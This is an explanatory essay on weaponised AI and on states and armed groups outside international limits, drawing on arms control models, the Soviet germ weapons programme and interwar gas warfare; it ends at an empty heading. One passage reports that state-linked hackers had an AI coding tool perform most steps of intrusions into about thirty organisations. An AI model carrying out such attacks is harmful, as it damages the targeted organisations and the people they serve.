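# Weaponised AI outside international limits: why some states and armed groups will not comply, and how defence can plan for them

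## What limits exist and who stands outside them

Weaponised AI is artificial intelligence that selects or attacks targets, or that is used directly to cause military harm, for example by breaking into an enemy's computer networks. Governments have discussed whether to restrict parts of it for more than ten years, but as of December 2026 they have not agreed on a treaty specific to it. If they agree on one, some states will probably refuse to join, some members may cheat or leave, and armed groups will have no way to sign. Defence planners therefore have to prepare for opponents who use weapons that the planners' own side has given up. Earlier bans, such as those on poison gas and landmines, left defenders with the same problem.

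### What counts as weaponised AI

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks a target without further human action. The best-known reported case comes from Libya, where forces allied to the government in Tripoli used drones against retreating fighters in 2020. A United Nations panel of experts described munitions that could attack without a data link to their operator, a "fire, forget and find" capability, as quoted in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* by the British advocacy group Article 36. The panel did not establish whether the drones killed anyone in that mode, so its account is better evidence that such weapons had reached a battlefield than of what they did there. According to *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), autonomous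 weapons are already in use, and the people who launch them will often not know exactly who or what they will hit.

In September 2026, governments agreed on a more exact wording in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Nearly every term was disputed. China, Israel, Russia and the United States had insisted on the word "lethal", while most states feared it would create a loophole for weapons that only injure people or wreck equipment (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). India, Japan and Singapore wanted "identifying"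 included so that the definition would not cover ordinary guided missiles.

The ICRC (2026) called the result workable and urged states not to narrow it. The lawyer Aurel Sari is less satisfied. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, points out that the test is what a combination of parts can do, so a sensor or a data-processing program might count as part of a weapon merely because it could send data to one. Türkiye accepted the text only as a technical reference that sets no new legal standard, according to a United Nations transcript of the talks. The wider meaning, without the word "lethal", is more useful for planning a defence, since a drone that attacks radar sets needs stopping as much as one that attacks people.

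Terminal guidance, a closely related technology, is software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target. Some weapons that use it are autonomous, but many are not, because a person chose the target.

Other AI tools propose targets and leave the attack to people. Israel's military has described a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, that analyses intelligence data and recommends targets in Gaza to human analysts, who then check them. Such a tool falls outside the September 2026 wording as long as a person actually intervenes, though that person may have little influence over the decision. Pearson notes in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* that human judgment becomes hard to apply once algorithms filter the targets and generate the strike recommendations, sometimes in seconds.

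AI can also do harm without a physical weapon. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, had used its programming tool Claude Code against about thirty organisations, and that the tool had carried out most of the steps of the intrusion. Other customers use the same tool to write ordinary business software, which makes this kind of weaponised AI particularly hard to define in a treaty.

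### Treaties, resolutions and declarations

A treaty is an agreement that states accept as law between them. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out how treaties work, defines a party as a state that has consented to a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Every other state is a "third State", or non-party. Signature is often only a first step, because most arms control treaties bind a state only once it has also ratified them, usually after a vote at home.

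A treaty binds only states that consent to it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates no "obligations or rights for a third State without its consent". Article 35 is stricter about obligations, requiring that the parties intend to place one on the outside state and that this state expressly accept it in writing. The principle comes from Roman contract law. It applies to states because they are legally equal, and two states that could make law for a third would be governing it.

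There are two narrow ways around this. A rule can become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, once states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. A state that objects openly and consistently while the custom is forming can usually stay exempt. The UN Security Council can also impose duties on every UN member, as it did in 2004 when it ordered all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. But this power also rests on consent, since members accepted it when they joined the UN, and any of the five permanent members, which include China, Russia and the United States, can veto its use. For autonomous weapons, neither route looks promising while leading military powers object to new binding rules.

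A resolution of the UN General Assembly is weaker because, outside the UN's internal business, such as its budget, it is only a recommendation. Every UN member has a vote and no state has a veto. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a typical example, "calls upon" the parties to the CCW to finish drafting the elements of an instrument and "encourages" states to hold further exchanges. It does not require any government to scrap, alter or even declare a weapon, and it created no new duties for the 164 states that voted in favour or the six that voted against.

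In a political declaration, governments endorse a set of principles and promise to act on them, but the promise is not legally binding. They do not have to ratify the declaration, and they can stop complying without formally withdrawing. The United States launched one on the responsible military use of AI in 2023. Others have come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began the same year. Pearson reports that both the United States and China declined to sign the text at the February 2026 summit in Spain, even though it had no legal force.

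### What applies today

The general law of war already covers AI. It requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians, to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions beforehand. States have agreed by consensus in the CCW talks that this law applies to lethal autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The UN General Assembly has reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon, autonomous or otherwise, that cannot comply with that law. Many states must also review whether new weapons are legal before fielding them, under Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified that addition, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

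Older treaties also apply when AI is used for something they already cover. The ban on chemical weapons, for example, applies whether a person or a program releases the gas.

States disagree mainly about whether these limits are enough. Most governments hold that the laws of war did not anticipate automated decisions about targets, whereas Russia contends that existing law already governs the technology and the United States prefers voluntary norms, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Bruun and colleagues set out a narrower legal question underlying this dispute, which is whether the law of war already requires human control and judgment. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argue that it does, if only by implication, while the United States regards human control and judgment as useful guidance on how to comply. A state that lets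 a weapon seek out targets with no meaningful human control is therefore breaking the law today on the Austrian reading, but may be acting lawfully on the American one if the attack meets the ordinary legal tests.

No treaty settles what limits apply to weaponised AI. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave their experts until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord, without committing themselves to binding rules. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but Pearson notes that it exempts defence and national security. A treaty on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work) has only been proposed.

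### Four ways of being outside

Defection means acting against a limit that others keep. A state can do it by staying out, by cheating in secret or by withdrawing, and an armed group can do it without ever having had the choice of joining. Nuclear and chemical weapons supply a short example of each:

- Never joining: India and Pakistan stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998.
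- Cheating as a member: Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and ran a secret nuclear weapons programme until the Gulf War of 1991.
- Withdrawing: North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear device three years later.
- Being a non-state group: Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, made the nerve gas sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

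The law treats these cases differently. India and Pakistan did not breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they never joined it. A state that has joined a treaty can normally withdraw lawfully if it gives the required notice, which is three months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though whether North Korea met the conditions is still disputed. Iraq remained a party to the treaty and clearly breached it.

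For a defender, the more practical difference between refusing to join an agreement, withdrawing from it and cheating on it is how much warning each gives. A refusal is public, often for years, and a withdrawal takes effect on a known date. A cheat tries to look compliant, so negotiators put great effort into verification, the means of checking that parties keep an agreement.

Armed groups cannot become parties to arms control treaties, so nobody can hold them to a weapons ban through the usual means of ratification, inspection and diplomatic complaint. They still have some legal obligations, because the Geneva Conventions of 1949 include a minimum set of rules that binds every side in a civil war, including rebels. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina's report for the UN's disarmament research institute on five regional consultations held in 2025, records that participants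 consistently raised the spread of AI-enabled capabilities to armed groups as a concern.

A government can also belong to an institution and still avoid a limit that other members want. Russia and the United States are both parties to the CCW, which works by consensus. Any single member can therefore block a new rule, and then has no need to cheat or withdraw.

### The "rogue state" label

American officials have called governments that flout international limits "rogue states". President Bill Clinton used the term in January 1994, with Iran and Libya as examples, and later that year his national security adviser, Anthony Lake, wrote of five "backlash states": Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Officials believed these governments sought weapons of mass destruction, backed terrorism and could not be relied on to respond to ordinary diplomacy. The State Department replaced "rogue states"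 with "states of concern" in 2000, but the administration of George W. Bush soon brought the older term back.

The label "rogue state" has no standing in international law, and critics have objected that Washington applied it for political convenience. The political scientist Robert Litwak argued in 2000 that Cuba was on the list because of American domestic politics, while Syria, which fitted the criteria better, was left off. He also thought the term made policy worse, because it lumped together countries with little in common and made later negotiation look like appeasement. Noam Chomsky and William Blum each published a book that year applying the term to the United States. Defenders of the term could point to governments with long records of broken commitments, such as North Korea's, but those records can be described treaty by treaty without the label.

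The "rogue regime" label also fails for weaponised AI, because no theory of rogue regimes would group together the six states that voted against the General Assembly's 2025 resolution: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. States' positions can also change. The United States had voted for the previous year's resolution, and Bruun and colleagues attribute its shift partly to the change of administration.

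"Outsider" is a better word because it carries fewer assumptions. It means any state or group that is not bound by a limit or that breaks it, including both a superpower that defends its position on legal grounds and a sect that has a laboratory. The term applies to a particular limit, so a state can be an outsider to the landmine ban while complying fully with the chemical weapons treaty.

### Five responses

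Governments can respond to an outsider in five broad ways, which they can combine. Supply denial means keeping chips, parts, models or knowledge from the outsider. Protection means reducing the harm from an attack, for example with interceptors, jamming or patched software. Threatening retaliation means promising to respond if the outsider uses a weapon, in order to deter its use. Pre-emption means sabotaging or attacking a weapons programme before the outsider can complete it. Matching means building the same kind of weapon.

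## Why defection is to be expected, and the Soviet germ weapons programme

Governments break weapons treaties when they expect to gain more from a weapon than they risk by building it. In a simple model, a party gains G if it builds a banned weapon undetected, loses L if the other parties catch it, and gets zero if it keeps the treaty. G includes any benefit of the weapon, such as surprise in a war or leverage in a dispute. L includes sanctions, lost allies and an arms race.

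If the chance of detection is p, cheating brings a gain of G with probability 1 − p and a loss of L with probability p, so its expected value is (1 − p)G − pL. This is positive whenever p is below G/(G + L). If G is 10 and L is 5, the threshold is 10/15, or about 67%, so inspectors who catch six cheats in ten would fail to deter cheating. If L rises to 40, the threshold falls to 10/50, or 20%, and the same inspectors are more than good enough.

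A real government would struggle to put a number on any of these quantities, but heavy penalties can make up for poor inspection, and good inspection deters little if nobody punishes the violations it finds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations or act on them because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The charge is sweeping, but if it is even partly right, L is much smaller in practice than on paper. With G at 10 and L at only 1, cheating pays unless the chance of detection is above 91%.

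The risk that at least one government breaks a treaty successfully grows with the number that try. If ten governments each try to cheat, and each independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A planner who assessed the governments one at a time might dismiss all ten and miss this combined risk.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. All ten cheats may rely on the same blind spot in satellite coverage. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance of any success drops to 5%, but a success would produce ten armed cheats at once. At the other extreme, if no two could succeed together, the chance of any success would be 50%. Discovering one cheat can also prompt a search for the rest, or convince a neighbour that it needs the weapon too.

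The same arithmetic works against a cheat who must repeatedly escape detection. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply it to AI chips that carry a tamper-resistant device for proving how their owners use them. If inspectors test one finished device in every 1,000, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 doctored devices. Likewise, a secret weapons programme with a 5% chance of exposure each year has only a 36% chance of staying secret for twenty years.

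None of this applies to a state that openly stays outside a treaty. It has no violation to hide, so better inspection does not affect its choice. It weighs the weapon's value against the harm it expects from other states' open reactions, such as sanctions or matching weapons programmes. It loses most of the advantage of surprise, but it can use the weapon to threaten others, which a secret cheat cannot do. Russia and the United States would probably both stay outside a ban on autonomous weapons if one came into force tomorrow. Defenders would then have a fair idea of what they were facing, but there would be no treaty violation to punish.

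### What inspectors learn besides the answer

Governments often refuse inspections that could deter cheating by making detection more likely. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why, using a model in which one state may arm and another monitors it. The monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to abandon the deal and attack, or to outbuild a rival whose weaknesses it now knows.

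The simplest kind of deal relies on the watcher's own spies and satellites. Leaving out a discount for the future, it can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the watcher notices work that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by having a deal. W is what the cheat can expect once armed, V is what it can expect if the deal collapses, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the reward at risk, weighted by the chance that the cheating is discovered. Success is always discovered in this model, because a newly armed state wants to bargain with its weapon. The right side is the temptation to cheat. Faster or more decisive weapons increase that temptation, so they require closer watching.

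When spies and satellites are not enough, a state can let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspectors learned only whether a state was arming, and nothing else of military use, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to arm. With perfect monitoring, neither side would be militarily worse off than without a deal, and both would save the cost of an arms race. In their account, deals fail because inspectors would also learn other military secrets.

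Their most striking example is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors in the years before the American invasion of 2003. The office that had hidden the programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security. The CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. Full openness might therefore have got Saddam killed, even though it might also have prevented the war.

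Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and spies could watch it on the slipway. They never agreed similar limits on armies and air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so France wanted inspections. Britain resisted, partly because inspections would reveal how low its stocks of war material were. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard".

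The trade-off is sometimes negotiable. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on medium-range missiles, and later concluded that it could not accept its own proposal. The treaty that followed in 1987 used narrower inspections. At one factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

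Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings make up almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so the problem is significant. Motives are harder to establish, because a government that simply dislikes a limit also has good reason to complain about spies, and archives do not always show whether that complaint was the real reason or an excuse.

### Weapons that look like civilian goods

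Some weapons need much closer inspection than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The first property determines how closely inspectors have to look, and the second determines how much they will see that is unrelated to the inspection.

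Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But the technology occupies a few isolated sites, and an inspector at a reactor learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. States have therefore accepted quite intrusive nuclear inspections. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and which are also in use everywhere. They put five technologies in this group: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since the 1950s and space technology since about 1970. They found only one arms control agreement among the five, the Biological Weapons Convention, which they regard as a flawed exception because of its problems with verification.

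The talks on anti-satellite weapons, for example, got stuck in this zone. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators in 1978 wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about American military and civilian satellites.

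The sample is only five technologies, which the two scholars classified themselves. Some limits may also be missing because there was little demand for them. The Shuttle dispute is more persuasive than the count because both governments had reasons to want a ban, and the records show what stopped them.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". Their assessment applies better to software than to the data centres where companies train it.

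Software is the hardest thing to verify. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, points out that an update can change what a military system does without visibly changing the hardware. An inspector could approve a drone in the morning, and its owner could load different targeting software that afternoon. A proper check would mean examining the code or the model itself, but an inspector with that access could copy it or learn how to fool it.

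Although drones, unlike software, are physical objects, a drone for filming weddings can differ very little from one that drops grenades, and whether a drone is an autonomous weapon depends largely on its software. Inspecting only military factories would miss civilian ones that could also make weapons. But inspecting civilian factories, as Vaynman and Volpe note, would show a rival how many armed drones the country could build in a war, and perhaps how its best power systems work. There are also many possible makers, so even small individual chances of success add up.

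Data centres are more promising. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, often for months, in large buildings with heavy power connections. Satellites can find these buildings but cannot show whether the chips are running a chatbot or a model for picking targets. Inspectors inside the building would be close to some of the most valuable commercial secrets in the world. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks intended to get round this, though engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. Such checks are also better at detecting the training of a large model than its later use, because a finished model can run on far fewer chips.

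### Catching a defector before it gets ahead

Imperfect verification can still be useful, because early detection also reduces what a cheat can gain. In the small model, if quick discovery cuts G from 10 to 4 while L stays at 5, the threshold falls from 67% to 44%.

Aarne and Petrie apply a version of this argument to two rival powers that have agreed to restrain their AI development. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1. Winning an unrestrained race is worth U, and losing it is worth 0. The race ends in catastrophe for both sides with probability d, and that outcome is also worth 0. Otherwise, the side that defects first wins with probability w. Defecting first is then worth U × (1 − d) × w on average, and the agreement is stable as long as this is below 1.

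With U at 1.5 and d at 10%, the agreement holds if w is below 0.74. Two equal rivals who started racing at the same time would each have a w of 0.5, so a defector would need a head start big enough to give it odds of almost three to one. Aarne and Petrie think that fast detection could prevent such a head start. The result depends heavily on how much a government wants to win. If U is 2, the agreement fails once w passes 0.56, so even a small head start could break it.

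Fear of catastrophe can keep states in an agreement even where detection is poor. In this model, if the danger d is greater than 1 − 1/U, racing is not worth the risk even for a side that is certain to come first. When U is 1.5, the threshold is one third. The paper gives the threshold as 1/U, which does not follow from its own inequality. Aarne and Petrie concede that this result is unrealistic, since a state with an overwhelming lead could slow down and use some of that lead to work on safety. They also treat defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, which understates how attractive some leaders would find racing.

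The argument is a good reason to invest in early warning between two great powers, but it is much weaker when applied to a small state or an armed group that never joined the agreement. It also assumes that the injured side reacts as soon as it detects a breach, which the best-documented case of large-scale cheating does little to support.

### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ and toxin weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The treaty did not provide for inspections. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* notes that the Soviet Union was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official papers. Soviet leaders had already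 decided to break the treaty by the time their country signed it.

The fullest account of that decision comes from the weapons specialist Raymond Zilinskas, who with Milton Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet germ warfare scientists. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. The Soviet papers on it are still secret, and the scientists were not cleared to know what the leadership discussed, so he acknowledges that his explanation of Soviet motives is partly reconstruction.

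The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the late 1920s, but by the late 1960s some officers thought the work was achieving nothing. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the party leadership, wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West. He had apparently realised that the party would pay for a weapon but not for medicines. Genetic engineering was new, and he could argue that the Americans were bound to put it to military use. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had his own reasons to agree.

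In fact, President Richard Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme in November 1969, and the military destroyed its stocks while journalists watched. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited former American germ warfare buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing in secret. Zilinskas believes that senior intelligence officials must have known this was false, but did not necessarily tell decision-makers.

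According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas contend that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was making one too. In the small model, G is fixed, but in Moscow it seems to have grown with every report that the other side was cheating.

The Soviet leadership disguised the programme as civilian work by setting up Biopreparat, which looked like part of the drug and biotechnology industry but answered to the defence ministry. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, counts 52 sites and estimates that the whole system employed at least 50,000 people at its height, with perhaps another 15,000 in the military's own laboratories. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*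 similarly describes five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover. A separate, public decree of 1974 promoted biotechnology for medicine and farming, which gave the new laboratories an innocent explanation. The secret side had a higher classification than the nuclear weapons programme.

Davis estimates that at least nine sites in the Soviet programme could each make hundreds of tons of material, mainly the agents of diseases such as plague, anthrax and smallpox. Biopreparat probably cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first fifteen years, a small sum compared with the cost of nuclear weapons.

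In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed 68 people, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), a team that included the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from a military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther out along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak, and the team concluded that anthrax had escaped from the laboratory into the air.

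Western governments suspected as much early on. After newspapers reported a disaster, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified papers, reports that they found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the military site, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. The Office of the Historian's *Intelligence Assessment*, a formerly secret American paper of March 1980, put a "high probability" on an active germ weapons programme at Sverdlovsk. The State Department accepted that the accident involved germ weapon stocks, but dissented because it saw too little evidence of current production.

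The cheating had left a visible trace within five years of the treaty taking effect, yet the programme continued for more than another decade. Detection in the model therefore has to mean that other states notice something, can prove it, and are then willing to act. If the chances of these three steps are, say, 60%, 50% and 50%, the chance that a cheat is punished is only 15%. That is below the 20% threshold, so a state would still expect to gain from cheating even with L at 40.

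People rather than satellites eventually exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected in 1989. A joint British and American team secretly visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the organisation, defected in 1992. Hoffman (2010) published internal Soviet documents showing that the top leadership had debated how to maintain the cover-up while British and American diplomats protested. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992 and ordered an end to the programme. Russia agreed that September to let Western experts into the military laboratories, but never did so. Under Vladimir Putin, it again claimed that all the work had been defensive.

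Other states had done very little to protect themselves in the meantime. Davis writes that after 1972 Western governments moved or retired their specialists, closed intelligence desks and cut budgets. In 1979 a senior British official called the threat "nebulous". Zilinskas judges that every NATO country would have been poorly prepared for an attack with these weapons. NATO's nuclear arsenal may have discouraged an attack of any kind, but nobody could make a specific threat about a weapon that might not exist. The treaty probably made its honest members more vulnerable, because they reduced their defences along with their weapons.

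Western governments acted more energetically after the Soviet collapse, mainly by paying former weapons institutes to take up peaceful work. This was a kind of supply denial, meant to keep scientists and germ cultures from ending up in other countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) reports that American participants came to think the personal and institutional ties it formed might do much to stop germ weapons spreading. But most of the aid to the former Soviet Union went towards reducing nuclear dangers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*, and nobody outside Russia knows for certain how much of the programme is gone.

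The model mostly fits the Soviet case. Soviet leaders thought the weapons would be valuable, Zilinskas lists the good prospects for secrecy among their main reasons, and the treaty set no penalty worth fearing. However, the model does not account for Ovchinnikov, who gained a budget. Heavier penalties might have deterred the leaders, but would not have stopped the people who gave them false reasons to cheat.

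### Limits that hold without inspectors

More than 180 states belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and as far as anyone knows the great majority have never tried to do what the Soviet Union did. A few other programmes of the period are well documented, including those of Iraq and South Africa. Iraq had signed the treaty but did not ratify it until 1991, while South Africa had been a party since 1975. If weak inspection were enough to cause cheating, we would expect far more cases.

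One reason is that most governments have no use for germ weapons. The weapons are hard to control, and a state with good conventional forces or a nuclear ally has little to gain from them. For such a state, G in the model is close to zero or negative, and it will comply even if no one is watching. The American decision of 1969 came more than two years before the treaty, and one official reason for it was that the weapons were not militarily useful. Davis disagrees and thinks the American programme had produced weapons that worked, but compliance depends on what a government believes about the weapons, even if it is mistaken.

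A state may also keep a limit because it expects its rivals to drop theirs if it cheats. This reciprocity is one way L can be large without any formal penalty. Fear of retaliation in kind helped restrain the use of poison gas in the Second World War. Vaynman and Volpe also found eight technologies, including warships, machine guns and laser weapons, that states had agreed to limit without providing for inspections. Each side could recognise these weapons with its own intelligence. Without such visibility, a government may retaliate against a breach that never happened, as the Soviet Union seems to have done with anthrax.

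Reputation matters too, though its effect is less predictable. In 1938 the Soviet defence chief, Kliment Voroshilov, said publicly that his country was fully prepared to use gas and germs if its enemies did. Zilinskas reports that the leadership regarded this as a serious indiscretion because it spoiled the country's peaceful image. Fifty years later, the same concern helped to keep Biopreparat hidden. A government that cares about its reputation may decide that cheating is too risky if the country has a free press and employees who talk, but in a closed country it may put more effort into hiding the cheating.

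These reasons are less reassuring for weaponised AI than for germs. Armies already use AI in combat and want more of it, so G is not close to zero, and rivals' satellites cannot see much of the technology. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that, for technologies in the dead zone, governments should try to restrict how states use a weapon, not whether they have it. Other states can often see an attack even when they could never have found the software, but only after the damage is done. The 1925 ban on gas warfare was a limit of this kind, prohibiting use but not stockpiling.

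## Poison gas, 1925 to 1945: a ban backed by masks and the threat of reply

Governments signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925. It bans the use of gas and germs in war, but not their possession. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, reads it as a contract because the parties "agree to be bound as between themselves". If one party uses gas in a war, its victim may reply with gas. The parties also owe nothing under the Protocol to states that never joined or to insurgent groups.

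Many governments stated this when they joined. Britain ratified on 9 April 1930 with two reservations, which the government later set out in Parliament (Hansard, 1955). Under the first, the Protocol bound Britain only towards states that had also joined. Under the second, Britain would "cease to be bound" towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke the ban. A gas attack by one enemy would therefore have freed Britain to use gas against that enemy's allies too.

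The Protocol had no inspectors. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geneva Protocol*, its contractual form and the reservations made it in effect a no-first-use agreement. When the United States joined in April 1975, its reservation was narrower than Britain's. It kept a right of reply with chemical weapons only, according to the list of parties in *Geneva Protocol 1925*, so its promise on germ weapons did not depend on what an enemy did. The later treaties on germ and chemical weapons abandoned reciprocity, and their members promise "never under any circumstances" to use or possess the weapons. Zanders notes that most states have since withdrawn their reservations to the Protocol.

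### Why the negotiators banned only use

The United States had come to the 1925 arms trade conference with a plan to ban exports of poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry saw at once that this supply denial would leave them defenceless while the big producers kept their factories. Delegates also struggled to distinguish war gases from industrial chemicals. At the League of Nations five years earlier, the French delegate René Viviani had warned that gas production would be even harder to control than gun production.

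The Brazilian delegate, Admiral de Souza e Silva, pointed out that a powerful state outside the agreement would endanger even the gas producers inside it. The conference worried most about Soviet Russia, which was absent. Italy's General de Marinis predicted that Russia "would certainly make reserves concerning the use of toxic gases". The Soviet Union joined with reservations on 5 April 1928. Italy had joined without any two days earlier, and became the first party to break the Protocol on a large scale.

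States could ban the use of gas without settling these arguments about factories and trade. Under such a ban, they could also lawfully keep gas for retaliation and prepare to survive an attack. Hungary, whose peace treaty forbade it to own gas, had asked the conference to exempt protective equipment from any export ban.

### Ethiopia and China

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, about two weeks after Ethiopia joined the Protocol. *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart, 2009) finds no reliable sign of gas until December, when an Ethiopian offensive cut some Italian supply lines. Italian aircraft then dropped tear gas and asphyxiating gas over the Takkaze valley. They next dropped bombs of sulphur mustard, a liquid that blisters the skin and damages the lungs, and later sprayed it from tanks they carried. Most Ethiopian soldiers wore light clothing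 and went barefoot or in sandals.

American military intelligence later put the total at 4,336 mustard bombs and 540 bombs of an irritant meant to make soldiers tear off their masks. A Soviet estimate attributes 15,000 of 50,000 Ethiopian casualties to gas, while Emperor Haile Selassie told the League of Nations that mustard had killed tens of thousands. Grip and Hart doubt that anyone will ever establish the true figure, but judge that gas helped turn the fighting in Italy's favour.

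Italy argued that the Protocol did not forbid gas as a reply to war crimes, and accused the Ethiopians of using expanding bullets. This extended a right to answer gas with gas to cover any atrocity. Italian forces also made some captured foreign medical staff sign statements denying the reports of gas, and Italy did not officially admit using it until 1996. Britain and France, which hoped for Italian help against Germany, did little. Ethiopia had no gas, so it could not use its own right to reply in kind.

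Japan signed the Protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1970, so the Protocol did not bind it towards China, which had joined in 1929. The Japanese army secretly began making gas on the island of Okunoshima that year, according to Wakabayashi's *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* (1992). Wakabayashi's *Documents on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* describes how the army used gas after full-scale war began in July 1937, at first mainly for tests and training. Many field commanders objected because they thought gas demeaning and feared that their troops would come to depend on it. By the spring of 1938, Chinese resistance had worn down those objections. An order of 13 May 1939 told units to use "special material yellow", a code name for blister gas, and to study its value in operations. Two Japanese historians conclude that only gas saved the army from a disastrous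 defeat at Ichang in October 1941.

The scale is uncertain here too. By November 1941 China had reported 876 gas attacks, a figure that American military intelligence said it could not check. After the war a Chinese officer told Allied prosecutors in Tokyo that gas had caused 26,968 casualties, including 2,086 deaths, but the prosecutors dropped the charge and no court tested the evidence.

Even confirming a single attack could be difficult. In 1937 an American officer and two naval doctors visited suspected mustard casualties in Nanjing ten days after the alleged attack. One of the naval doctors said "it might have been scabies", although the hospital's own doctors certified that it was gas. Better evidence followed in 1938, when a British doctor examined 19 sick soldiers and a laboratory in Hong Kong analysed a captured gas canister. Wakabayashi finds that American officials had a surprisingly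 accurate picture by late 1941 but showed little concern.

In June 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt publicly threatened to retaliate in kind if Japan continued to use gas against China. Evidence gathered for the Tokyo trial points to authorised gas attacks up to 1942, but a Chinese general reported finding gas shells on a battlefield in 1943. The threat may have reduced the attacks without ending them.

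### Europe, and the gas chambers

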